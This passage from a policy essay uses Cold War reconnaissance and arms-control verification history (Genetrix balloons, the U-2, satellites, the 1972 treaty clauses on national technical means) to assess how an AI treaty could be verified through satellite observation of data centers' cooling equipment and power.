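This inference is reasonable, but the organization that made it would otherwise have had to blame its own equipment. Pedlow and Welzenbach also mention balloons that used up their ballast too early and sank. The sharp fall in recoveries is hard to explain without Soviet fighters, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could say how many balloons the fighters shot down.

The balloons were easy targets. American radars in Europe could follow them for up to 150 miles beyond the border, and Strategic Air Command assumed that Soviet radars could do the same. The metal bars that held the equipment together made the balloons easier to track. The Air Force was under orders to fly them no higher than 55,000 feet, which it already knew Soviet fighters could reach. From shortly after noon, the balloons also sank to between 40,000 and 45,000 feet as their gas cooled. Atlas Obscura reports that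 Soviet MiG fighters attacked at first light, when the balloons were still low after the night.

Strategic Air Command tried to adapt by sending the lower-flying type of balloon across the border from Germany in darkness, flying the balloons as high as the ceiling allowed, and delaying the radio beacons so that Soviet trackers could not use them. At Giebelstadt the delay grew from 60 hours to 110, according to StratoCat. The command also planned to remove a metal water container that showed up on radar and asked for permission to fly higher, but the launches stopped before it could make all these changes.

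By chance, a steel bar on each balloon was the right length to resonate with the pulses of a common Soviet radar, and Western listening posts used the effect to locate several previously unknown radars. The Americans also learned how Soviet and allied air defenses passed a target from one unit to the next and how high their fighters could intercept it. This intelligence was valuable, but a verifier could hardly rely on a method that works by provoking the other side's air force.

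### What came back

Published counts of recovered Genetrix payloads differ, mostly because people stopped counting at different dates. Strategic Air Command closed its statistics on March 5, 1956, and the most common count is 44. Pedlow and Welzenbach give 46, including one found more than a year later and another found in 1958. They subtract four payloads whose cameras had failed and eight whose pictures had no intelligence value, which leaves 34 useful ones. Subtracting the four failures from 44 gives 40, the number of missions from which the Air Force obtained photographs. Subtracting the other eight gives 32, the number of useful payloads reported in The Space Review.

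Radio Free's *U.S. Sent Weather Balloons to Spy on China and the Soviet Union* (2023) cites a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy satellite agency, that gives 512 launches and 54 recoveries, eight more recoveries than the CIA's 46. Eight balloons listed by the Air Force may explain the difference. They were first counted as successful launches but later turned up in Europe.

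The film held 13,813 usable exposures, about a twentieth of what the Air Force had expected for the number of launches. It had predicted about 1.4 million from 2,500 balloons, which would be about 290,000 from the 516 that flew. The pictures covered 1,116,449 square miles of the Soviet Union and China, about 9 percent of the two countries. Most of the photographs showed clouds, according to The Space Review. Even so, Pedlow and Welzenbach rank the collection among the best and most complete photography of the Soviet Union since the Second World War, though there had been little before it.

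The wind determined what the balloons photographed. Many drifted south over the Black Sea and on to the deserts of China, missing the higher latitudes where the most important targets lay. Of the 44 payloads in StratoCat's list, 30 came from Adana, one from Scotland and none from Norway. As a result, the film covered Siberia and China fairly well but European Russia and Soviet Central Asia poorly.

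Soviet defenses may have made this bias worse. Film came back only from balloons that fighters had not shot down, and a state is likely to put its best radars and fighters around the places it most wants to protect. The Americans would then have recovered the fewest photographs of the places they most needed to see.

### One discovery and a great many empty pictures

The one major find was a vast nuclear complex in Siberia, which the Americans called Dodonovo. A later CIA report places its residential and industrial area about 18 nautical miles northeast of Krasnoyarsk. The complex belonged to the closed city of Krasnoyarsk-26, where the Soviet Union built a secret plutonium plant. This is good evidence for the modest version of premise 1, because an unmanned camera, used without Soviet consent, revealed a highly important site that the state was trying to keep secret.

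Finding a nuclear complex was easier than understanding it. In May 1957 American agencies put the atomic sites near Krasnoyarsk on the target list for the U-2, a crewed spy plane. According to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, interpreters could need months of steady work, with the best available consultants, to establish what a U-2 photograph of an atomic plant showed. The buildings looked unfamiliar because Soviet engineers had not been able to copy American plants and had designed their own. People on the ground also helped. The National Security Archive has published a CIA report from someone who had worked on the construction site at Krasnoyarsk-26.

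Dodonovo also shows how a photograph can prove that something exists. Proving that something does not exist takes far more film. Suppose that an analyst starts with a probability p that a country has a certain kind of secret plant, and that c is the chance that the photographs would have revealed the plant if there were one. If the photographs show nothing, the probability that the plant exists becomes:

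p × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − p × c)

Suppose p is 50 percent, the photographs cover 9 percent of the country, and the plant is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Then c is 9 percent, and an empty result lowers the probability from 50 percent to about 48 percent.

An empty result is even weaker evidence when coverage is uneven. Suppose the country has a developed west, with 30 percent of the land and 80 percent of the likely sites for such a plant, and a remote east with the rest. The balloons photograph 2 percent of the west and 12 percent of the east. Total coverage is still 9 percent (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12), but the chance of photographing the plant is now only 4 percent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12). An empty result therefore lowers the probability that the plant exists from 50 percent to 49. If analysts would recognize the plant in only half of the pictures that contained it, the probability would fall only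 to about 49.5 percent.

To bring the probability down to 5 percent, the photographs would need about a 95 percent chance of revealing the plant. These numbers are invented, but no plausible ones would make Genetrix's coverage sufficient. An intelligence service could still value the film, because any discovery was a gain. A verifier looking for undeclared sites would mostly need to know that there were none, and film from a tenth of the territory gives almost no evidence of that.

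Pedlow and Welzenbach explain that some of the pictures of ordinary forests and streams later became useful as a baseline. When a U-2 or a satellite photographed the same place years afterwards, analysts could see what the Soviet Union had built there since. The same comparison could help find a new data center, but it requires a second photograph, and the balloons could not return to a chosen place.

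### The cover story and the protests

The Air Force said publicly that the balloons were studying the weather, and linked them to the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific program planned for 1957 and 1958. The Admiralty let the project use its air station at Evanton, but the Royal Air Force told its naval colleagues only about a weather study, according to StratoCat. Technicians set the cameras to start late so that captured film would not show the launch country and reveal where the balloons came from.

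This story could last only until the Soviets recovered some of the equipment, and hundreds of payloads came down inside the Soviet Union. CAFE's *The Ownership of the Upper Air* recounts that on February 5, 1956, Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wrote to the American ambassador to protest "a gross violation of Soviet airspace". The Soviet Union also protested to the countries that had hosted the launches. East European governments complained to international aviation authorities that the balloons endangered airliners, an objection that would also have applied to real weather balloons of that size.

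On the evening of February 9, Soviet officials showed the press dozens of captured payloads at the Spiridonovka Palace in Moscow. StratoCat's *News Archive* lists balloon envelopes, cameras, ballast boxes and pictures from the captured film among the exhibits. Weather research does not explain a camera with two lenses and 500 exposures. The Soviets apparently used some of the unexposed film, which resisted radiation well, in the spacecraft that photographed the far side of the Moon in 1959.

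Eisenhower had already stopped the launches, but the team at Adana released nine more balloons on February 6 before the order reached them. All nine entered Soviet territory and none reached the recovery zone, according to StratoCat. The next day Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Soviet Union that the United States would release no more "weather research" balloons. He kept to the cover story and did not apologize.

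Pedlow and Welzenbach quote Eisenhower's judgment that the "legitimate grounds for irritation" outweighed whatever the United States had gained from the balloons. By calling the grounds legitimate, he conceded that the Soviet complaint had some merit. The CIA, which was about to send the U-2 over the same territory, feared that anger over the balloons would turn the president against all such flights. When the Air Force proposed a higher-flying balloon only five weeks later, Eisenhower replied that he was "not interested in any more balloons".

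Genetrix supports premise 1 only in part. It produced knowledge of closed places without consent, but could not do so reliably, because the Air Force could not choose what to photograph, could not repeat a photograph, and could hardly get a balloon across after the first two weeks. It also shows that premise 2 is incomplete, because that premise concerns only the signature. The Soviet Union did not need to hide Dodonovo from the balloons if it could shoot them down. Any observer whose instruments must enter the other side's territory has this problem, even when the target is easy to see.

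Eisenhower relented in 1958, after the Air Force found a seasonal wind that might carry balloons across the Soviet Union at about 110,000 feet, perhaps too high for Soviet radar to detect. He approved the flights but ordered that the balloons carry no timer to release the camera automatically, for fear of dropping one on Soviet soil. The Air Force left the timers in, and nobody reset them when the launch was delayed. One of the three cameras fell in Poland and later went on display in Moscow. The CIA proposed balloons again in 1964, this time to pick up signals from Soviet missile tests, but the White House committee that approved reconnaissance flights made clear it would not allow any balloon over the Soviet Union.

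## How observation without permission became a treaty right

Premise 3 is that states came to accept observation without consent as a basis for treaties. Genetrix is poor evidence for this, because the Soviet Union shot the balloons down and no treaty limited the bases and factories they photographed, so they verified nothing. But in 1972, sixteen years after the last Genetrix launch, the Soviet and American governments signed two agreements that depended on unmanned cameras passing over each other's territory.

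Four forms of observation are easy to confuse. Trespass is entry into another state's airspace without permission. States at first only tolerated observation from orbit. National technical means are a state's own remote sensors once a treaty has recognized and protected them. Cooperative observation has the observed state's agreement and help.

| Form of observation | Cold War examples | May the observed state stop it? | May the observed state hide from it? |
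|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass | Genetrix balloons, U-2 flights over the Soviet Union | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerated observation from orbit | Corona satellites in the 1960s | No clear rule, but neither side attacked the other's satellites | Yes |
| National technical means | Satellites under the 1972 agreements | No | Not deliberately, where the treaty's limits are concerned |
| Cooperative observation | Eisenhower's Open Skies offer of 1955, which the Soviet Union refused | It has agreed not to | It has agreed to be seen |

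A state that only tolerates satellite observation is still free to put a roof over anything it wants to hide. The 1972 agreements banned some of this concealment.

### Open Skies and the U-2

Eisenhower first tried to photograph the Soviet Union with its consent. At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, he made the proposal known as Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed the idea as espionage. The Soviet Union had more to lose, because American bases, unlike Soviet ones, were already fairly easy to find from public sources. The proposal was meant to reduce the fear of surprise attack and had no arms limit attached, so even Open Skies would not have been verification in the strict sense. Five months later Eisenhower approved the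 spy balloon program Genetrix.

The law on aircraft was reasonably clear. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Dulles suggested in February 1956 that nobody had settled who owned the upper air, but the Genetrix balloons flew low enough for fighters to reach.

The U-2 corrected the worst technical faults of the balloons. A pilot could steer it to a chosen target and photograph the same place again, and at about 70,000 feet it flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It first crossed the Soviet Union on July 4, 1956. Soviet radar tracked it almost from the start, and Moscow protested within days. The United States sent about two dozen more flights over Soviet territory in the next four years. On May 1, 1960, a missile brought down Francis Gary Powers near Sverdlovsk. American officials again claimed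 that the aircraft was studying the weather. The Soviets again had the wreckage to disprove the claim, and this time they had also captured the pilot alive. The flights had produced excellent photographs, but the Soviet Union had never accepted them, and Eisenhower ended them after a summit in Paris collapsed over the affair.

### Why the Soviet Union put up with satellites

Corona, a secret satellite program run by the CIA and the Air Force, first returned film from orbit in August 1960, less than four months after Powers was shot down. That one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, though in much less detail. The Soviet Union welcomed Corona no more than the U-2, but its response was far milder.

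One reason was the nature of an orbit. A low satellite circles the earth in about 90 minutes, during which the earth turns through 22.5 degrees:

360° × (1.5 hours ÷ 24 hours) = 22.5°

Each pass therefore crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometers west of the one before, and a satellite on a steep orbit soon passes over nearly every country. Because a satellite cannot turn back at a border as a pilot can, requiring permission from every state below would have made spaceflight impossible. The Soviet Union had itself set the precedent in October 1957, when it flew Sputnik over dozens of countries without asking and none of them seriously protested.

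The Soviet Union also could not reach a satellite in 1960. This explains why it did not attack American satellites in the first few years, but not why it held back later. Both sides had developed antisatellite weapons by the end of the decade and still left each other's satellites alone.

Reciprocity probably mattered more. In 1962 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations were still proposing to outlaw the use of satellites to gather intelligence. That year the Soviet Union began photographing the United States with its own satellites, and in 1963 it dropped the proposal. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allowed all states to use space and barred claims of sovereignty there, but did not forbid photography. Having its own satellites gave the Soviet government an obvious interest in protecting them, though the timing does not prove that this was why it changed its position.

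Satellites also caused less embarrassment. They left no wreckage for the Soviets to display in a Moscow palace, and for years both governments avoided discussing them in public.

Countries never extended their tolerance of satellite observation to balloons. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States, even though Chinese satellites photograph the country every day.

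### A test ban fitted to the instruments

The 1963 test ban relied on national technical means before any treaty mentioned them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating an end to all nuclear tests since 1958. By 1963 they could detect most explosions in the open air from debris and sound, and explosions in the ocean through the sound channel that Ewing had studied. The United States was about to launch satellites that could detect radiation from a test in space.

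Underground tests were harder to identify from a distance. The rock trapped the debris, and the seismic waves could look like those of a small earthquake. The American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and by early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three and regarded even those as an opening for spies. The two sides could not agree, so the treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but forbids an underground explosion only if radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the state that carried it out.

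The treaty has no clause on verification. Each party relied on its own instruments to detect violations, which is good evidence for premise 3. But the parties reached agreement by permitting the tests that those instruments could not reliably identify. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. An AI treaty limited to what satellites can find might likewise cover the largest data centers and leave developers free to continue training in smaller ones.

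The next limit on testing was a number, which makes it a closer parallel to a compute threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite it as a precedent for their own FLOP limits. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the two superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. A distant observer had to estimate that force from the strength of the seismic waves, using a relation of roughly this form:

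seismic magnitude ≈ constant + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant depends on the local rock. If the observer's value is too low by 0.3, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of about 2.5 (10^(0.3/0.75)), and a lawful test of 100 kilotons looks like a forbidden one of 250. Something like this happened in the 1980s, when the American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The Americans had calibrated their estimates in Nevada, where the rock carried seismic waves less well than the rock under the main Soviet test site. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides agreed to allow measurements at each other's test sites.

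A FLOP limit would need a similar conversion, from something an outsider can measure, such as electric power, to the number of operations performed.

### What the parties promised in 1972

On May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement, part of SALT I, froze the number of launchers for those missiles. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the agreements followed intensive research into ways to verify limits without entering the other side's territory.

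The clauses on verification are Article XII of the ABM Treaty, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), and Article V of the other agreement, reproduced in San Diego State University's *Interim Agreement on Certain Measures* (1972). Their wording is almost identical. Each party:

1. uses its national technical means to check compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law";
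2. promises not to interfere with the other party's national technical means when they operate in that manner;
3. promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification of the treaty by those means, although it need not change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul.

Premise 3 covers only observation that meets the condition about international law. Satellites meet it, but a balloon or spy plane that enters another state's airspace without permission does not, so the promise of non-interference would not have protected Genetrix or the U-2. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes photography from overflights among the national technical means of the early 1970s, but an aircraft without the other side's consent could lawfully contribute only from outside the other side's airspace. States accepted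 observation by uncrewed satellites without case-by-case permission, but they did not accept it from balloons.

Neither agreement contains the word "satellite", and the United States did not publicly admit until 1978 that it photographed the Soviet Union from orbit. The term "national technical means" also covered more than satellites. An agreed statement to the ABM Treaty, in a copy from the Federation of American Scientists, exempts large radars used for this purpose from a size limit.

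The ban on concealment is narrow. It applies only to measures that hinder verification of that particular treaty, so the Soviet Union could still hide a tank factory. It also forbids only deliberate concealment and allows existing practices to continue. The American delegation worried about this during the negotiations and made a formal statement stressing that the ban applied to submarines being fitted out or berthed, which a state could easily hide.

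The negotiators also chose limits that the cameras could check. The Interim Agreement restricted launchers, such as missile silos, which are large, fixed and slow to build. It did not restrict stored missiles or the number of warheads on each missile. Mobile launchers would have been much harder to count, and the two sides did not agree on how to restrict them. The United States withdrew its proposal for a ban and declared instead that it would consider deploying mobile launchers inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

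SALT II, the follow-on treaty that Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, assumed values for some hidden quantities. Under the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, every bomber of a type equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as carrying the largest number that any bomber of that type was equipped to carry. An AI treaty could similarly count every chip in a known data center as if it were always training. A verifier would then need to know only the number of chips, but the rule would also penalize owners who used their chips only for inference.

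### How the promises worked in practice

The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately to discuss suspicious activity. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department history of the complaints each side raised.

In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of a different design at several missile sites. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the Interim Agreement. The Soviets said they were control posts for launching missiles from other silos. Further intelligence supported this, but the United States did not close the matter until early 1977. Satellites had worked well for detecting the silos, but identifying their purpose took more than three years and required an explanation from the Soviets themselves.

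During 1974 the Soviet Union hid more and more of its work on strategic weapons. The concealment did not prevent the United States from verifying the agreements, but American officials feared it soon might and raised the matter with the Soviet side. By early 1975 the concealment had stopped expanding. In 1977 a large net appeared over a missile launcher being converted at a Soviet test range. The United States objected that the net could hide an increase in the silo's size. The Soviet side maintained that the agreement did not apply, but later removed the net.

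In 1975 American analysts investigated whether the Soviet Union had interfered with satellites by trying to blind them, perhaps with lasers. They concluded that the satellites had instead detected large fires from broken natural gas pipelines.

The State Department wrote this history in July 1979, when the Carter administration was trying to persuade the Senate to approve SALT II, so the department had a motive to present the system as a success. Still, the Senate committee's record contains cases in which each government changed its behavior after a complaint, which are better evidence of acceptance than the treaty language alone.

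### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

A missile on a test flight radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers. Foreign stations can listen too. One useful measurement is acceleration, because above the atmosphere:

mass = engine thrust ÷ acceleration measured on board

Suppose listeners have calculated from other readings that a missile's thrust is 300,000 newtons. If it accelerates at 50 meters per second squared, its mass is 6,000 kilograms. With the same thrust, a missile 5 percent heavier would accelerate at 47.6 meters per second squared. Differences of this size mattered under SALT II, which allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile and treated a change of more than 5 percent in certain weights as evidence of a new type.

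In 1978, during the negotiations, the Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry from tests of a large missile. The Americans regarded this as concealment. But Soviet engineers also had an ordinary military reason to keep test data secret, and much of the data had nothing to do with the treaty's limits.

The SALT II compromise allowed each party to encrypt telemetry, except where "deliberate denial of telemetric information" would impede verification. A party could therefore encrypt only the signals that the other side did not need for verification. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule. When Soviet officials asked which signals the Americans needed, the Americans refused to say, because the answer would have revealed what the United States could intercept and how it used those signals.

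SALT II never came into force, though *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, notes that both sides formally kept to its main limits until 1986. The START I treaty of 1991 largely settled the dispute about observation without consent by moving to cooperation. It forbade most encryption of test telemetry and required the parties to hand over recordings.

Verifying AI training would produce similar disputes. Data center owners have good commercial reasons to encrypt their network traffic and smooth their power draw with batteries. Either practice might remove evidence that a foreign government relies on, and that government might not want to say what evidence it had lost.

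### What the equivalent clauses for AI would be

Scher and colleagues have already written such clauses. Article X of their draft treaty adopts all three of the 1972 promises nearly word for word, with two important changes.

The first is a much wider definition of national technical means, which includes satellite, aerial, signals and thermal sensing, and also "cyber" capabilities. If that covers breaking into another state's computers, the promise of non-interference could forbid the victim from expelling the intruder or fixing the flaw that let it in. The draft retains the condition about international law, which might exclude such break-ins, but lawyers disagree about whether spying by computer is unlawful, and few governments would sign a clause that left this open.

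Wasil and colleagues create the same problem by using the term broadly. They propose commitments like those in START to protect remote sensing from interference, which would modestly extend existing practice. But their use of the term also covers whistleblowers and espionage on the electricity grid. States have promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, but have made no such promise about spies. A treaty would do better to name the sensors it protects. It could protect whistleblowers in a separate paragraph, as Scher and colleagues do.

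The second change drops the 1972 exemption for current construction practices from the draft's ban on deliberate concealment. This makes the ban stricter, which matters for data centers because their owners had no reason to design them for foreign observers.

Scher and colleagues do not expect remote sensing to be enough, so they add challenge inspections. However, an inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own sites. The two most important parties would have to rely heavily on what they could learn about each other without permission.

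The draft's timetable for disputes is fast by the standards of the 1970s, when the dispute over Soviet silos took years. A party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But a large data center could finish a training run at the draft's limit before the explanation was due.

Other proposals would make data centers easier to observe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips in separate buildings from other computers, so that a building's total power draw reflects only AI work. It also recommends keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. SALT II set a precedent by requiring certain aircraft to have "functionally related observable differences" from bombers, meaning visible features that showed they could not do a bomber's job. Such measures are cooperative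 even if no inspector visits, because the owner has to build the facility to suit the verifier.

None of the existing promises would carry over to AI. Each protected the verification of its own treaty, and several of those treaties have ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, had provisions on national technical means (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2018), but it expired on February 5, 2026. China was not a party to any of these treaties. It has signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in which Scher and colleagues find similar language, but it has not ratified it, and the treaty is not in force. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore count on an established tolerance of satellites, but they would have to negotiate new rules on non-interference and concealment.

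### Does a roof over cooling equipment count as concealment?

Suppose a foreign analyst estimates how much computing a data center can hold by counting its cooling units in satellite photographs. The units stand outdoors because they have to release heat into the air. The data center's owner then puts an ordinary roof over them. The roof keeps off sun and snow, but it also hides the units from the analyst.

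The closest precedent is a dispute about American missile silos. The United States had long used small shelters to keep bad weather out of silos during construction work. In 1973 it began using larger ones, of about 2,700 square feet (250 square meters). According to the Senate committee's briefing, between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The United States had 1,000 silos for these missiles, so the shelters covered about 1 percent of them at most.

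The Soviet Union complained that the shelters were deliberate concealment. The United States replied that they only protected against the weather, but in 1977 it reduced their size by almost half. The Soviets were still not satisfied, and in May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters. The parties then added a rule to SALT II that bans shelters over missile silos if they impede verification, whatever the owner's purpose.

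The legal answer for the data center depends on which wording an AI treaty adopts:

| Wording | Is the roof a violation? |
|---|---|
| ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement | No, if it is for the weather or such roofs were already normal practice |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No, if it is for the weather, but normal practice is no longer a defense in itself |
| A rule like the one for silos in SALT II | Yes, if it impedes verification, whatever its purpose |

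The first two versions require a judgment about the owner's motive, which satellite images cannot show. A roof added just after the treaty took effect, with no engineering benefit, would be suspicious, but a company could usually give a plausible reason for it, such as noise or snow. The version based on the silo rule avoids arguments about motive, but it could make thousands of harmless buildings unlawful. The United States could easily give up a few temporary shelters, whereas a data center may need its permanent roof to operate.

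The roof would also have to impede verification of a treaty provision. If the treaty limits each site's capacity, hiding the cooling units removes useful evidence. If it permits the data center and forbids only certain training runs, the number of units may be irrelevant, since the same equipment cools the chips during permitted work. Hot air would still escape from under the roof, so a thermal sensor might detect that the site was running even if a camera could not count the units.

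Negotiators could avoid much of this trouble by listing the equipment that must stay visible at declared sites and applying the rule only to new construction. Where a roof already exists, the owner could declare what is under it and let an inspector check once. Someone would still have to find any undeclared data center, which would be a violation with or without a roof.

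## What a data center shows to an observer outside

Premise 4 holds that AI training has a signature comparable to the ones that exposed Soviet bomb tests. The best candidate is heat. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat and has to release it outdoors, usually through equipment large enough to photograph from orbit. What an analyst can learn from the photographs depends on the size of the site and on how much the analyst knows about the chips inside. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the easy case of sites whose owners were not trying to hide them.

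### Why the heat has to come out

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, because it doesn't store energy as a battery does or turn it into motion as a motor does. The heat comes from resistance in the chip's tiny circuits as electric charge moves through them. A negligible amount of energy leaves the building as light in fiber-optic cables. A site that draws 10 megawatts therefore has to get rid of almost exactly 10 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs.

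One way to do this is to blow outdoor air across hot coils:

air needed per second = heat per second ÷ (heat capacity of air × rise in air temperature)

Warming a kilogram of air by one degree Celsius takes about 1,000 joules. If the air warms by 10 degrees, carrying away 10 megawatts of heat requires 1,000 kilograms of air every second (10,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 10)), or more than 800 cubic meters. Moving that much air takes either very large fans or hundreds of small ones.

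The other common way to remove heat is to evaporate water in a cooling tower. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so removing 10 megawatts of heat evaporates about four liters a second, or 360 tonnes a day. A tower still needs fans to draw air through it, and in cool weather some of the vapor condenses into a visible plume.

Like the debris from a bomb, this heat is an unavoidable by-product. But debris drifted across borders to waiting aircraft, whereas the warm air from a data center mixes with the atmosphere within a short distance. An observer therefore has to know where the site is and look directly at it.

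### What an analyst looks for

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centers and estimates their capacity partly from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, stand beside it. A nearby substation connects the site to the electricity grid.

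The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how to tell a data center's visible features apart. Cooling towers have a few circular fans, each several feet across. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with grids of much smaller fans, which can be seen separately only in very sharp images. Backup generators are long, thin boxes with no fans. The main building usually has a flat, pale roof. A warehouse may have a similar roof, but it also has trucks and loading areas along its edges.

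These patterns have exceptions. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, as are many water-cooled chillers worldwide. The most important exception is Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. The building still releases heat, but not through anything an analyst can easily count from above. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as owners pack more power into each building.

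Most of these features are recognizable in commercial images with pixels 50 centimeters wide, but Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or less for counting fans. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and more frequent images, but their pixels are 10 meters wide, larger than a large cooling fan. These images still show cleared land and new buildings.

Epoch AI rarely finds a site from images alone. It usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a building permit. For example, after its researchers read that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land in images of the county and recognized the buildings on it as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists says that ordinary satellite photography is not well suited to identifying data centers from scratch.

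In early December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites, which the institute estimates hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent and mostly American sites, so this figure is not a detection rate. Still, the database shows that a small organization using public sources can locate a substantial share of the world's AI chips when most owners make little effort to hide them.

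### Watching a site go up and start running

A large data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Workers clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and install cooling units and substations near the end. Each stage changes a large area of ground, so even occasional images can show how far the work has progressed. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show the floor layout, which an analyst could use to estimate how many rows of computers the building will hold.

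The study followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but its schedule was also unrealistic. It first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Images of the site gave an outside observer better information about its progress than the company's press releases did.

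The study's other case is closer to treaty verification. Elon Musk's company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to dismantle the extra turbines. In October a satellite image showed 12, within the 15 that the authorities had by then approved permanently. The observers had a specific rule to check, and the turbines it limited stood outdoors, where anyone overhead could count them. A treaty that limited cooling units or substations could work the same way, but the AI proposals limit computation.

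It is harder to tell whether a finished site is running. The Federation of American Scientists points out that little changes on the ground once construction ends, and that parked cars show only that staff are probably there. Epoch AI has found two better clues in its images: condensed water vapor above a cooling tower and a colored blur around the fans. Satellite cameras commonly record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in one place in red and in another in blue, while a stationary fan shows no colored blur.

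Thermal cameras, which measure the infrared radiation from warm surfaces, might show more directly whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site are active or dormant. SatVu is describing its own product, however, and the release does not compare the image with the site's records of what was running. The news report *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* attributes the same claims to the company.

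The claim about active and dormant areas is plausible, but measuring a site's power this way would be much harder. Near room temperature, a surface gives off about six watts more infrared radiation per square meter for each degree that it warms. Suppose that a 10-megawatt data center has a roof of 2,000 square meters, and that the roof is five degrees warmer than it would be if the chips were off:

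6 watts × 5 degrees × 2,000 square meters = 60,000 watts

That is less than 1 percent of the heat leaving the site. Most of the rest leaves in moving air and water vapor. A small change in wind or insulation could alter the roof's temperature without any change in the computing. Sunlight can deliver several hundred watts to each square meter of the roof, so a night image would be easier to interpret. The resolution is too coarse to count fans, since a fan 5.5 meters wide would be less than two pixels across.

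### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power mainly from the size of its cooling equipment rather than the equipment's temperature. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that computing capacity and construction cost can both be estimated from a site's power, and that cooling is a useful guide to power when nothing else is available.

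The analyst first works out what kind of cooling equipment the site has, then counts the units and their fans and measures the fans' diameter. Epoch AI compared these features with the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that they predict fairly well how much heat a unit can remove. Its model estimates each unit's capacity from these measurements, and multiplying by the number of units gives the total for the building.

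One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit for the site states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

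The two figures agree to within 1 percent.

The next step is to get from cooling to IT power, which is the power that the computing equipment itself can draw. The cooling system also removes some heat from lights and power supplies, so its capacity is somewhat higher than the IT power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power is higher still because the fans, pumps and chillers also use electricity. Epoch AI assumes that a facility's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power for large cloud companies such as Google, and 1.4 times for most others. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and total facility power, so 210 megawatts of cooling at a Google building would support between 175 and 210 megawatts of computing equipment.

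The last step requires an assumption about the chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power rating of one chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

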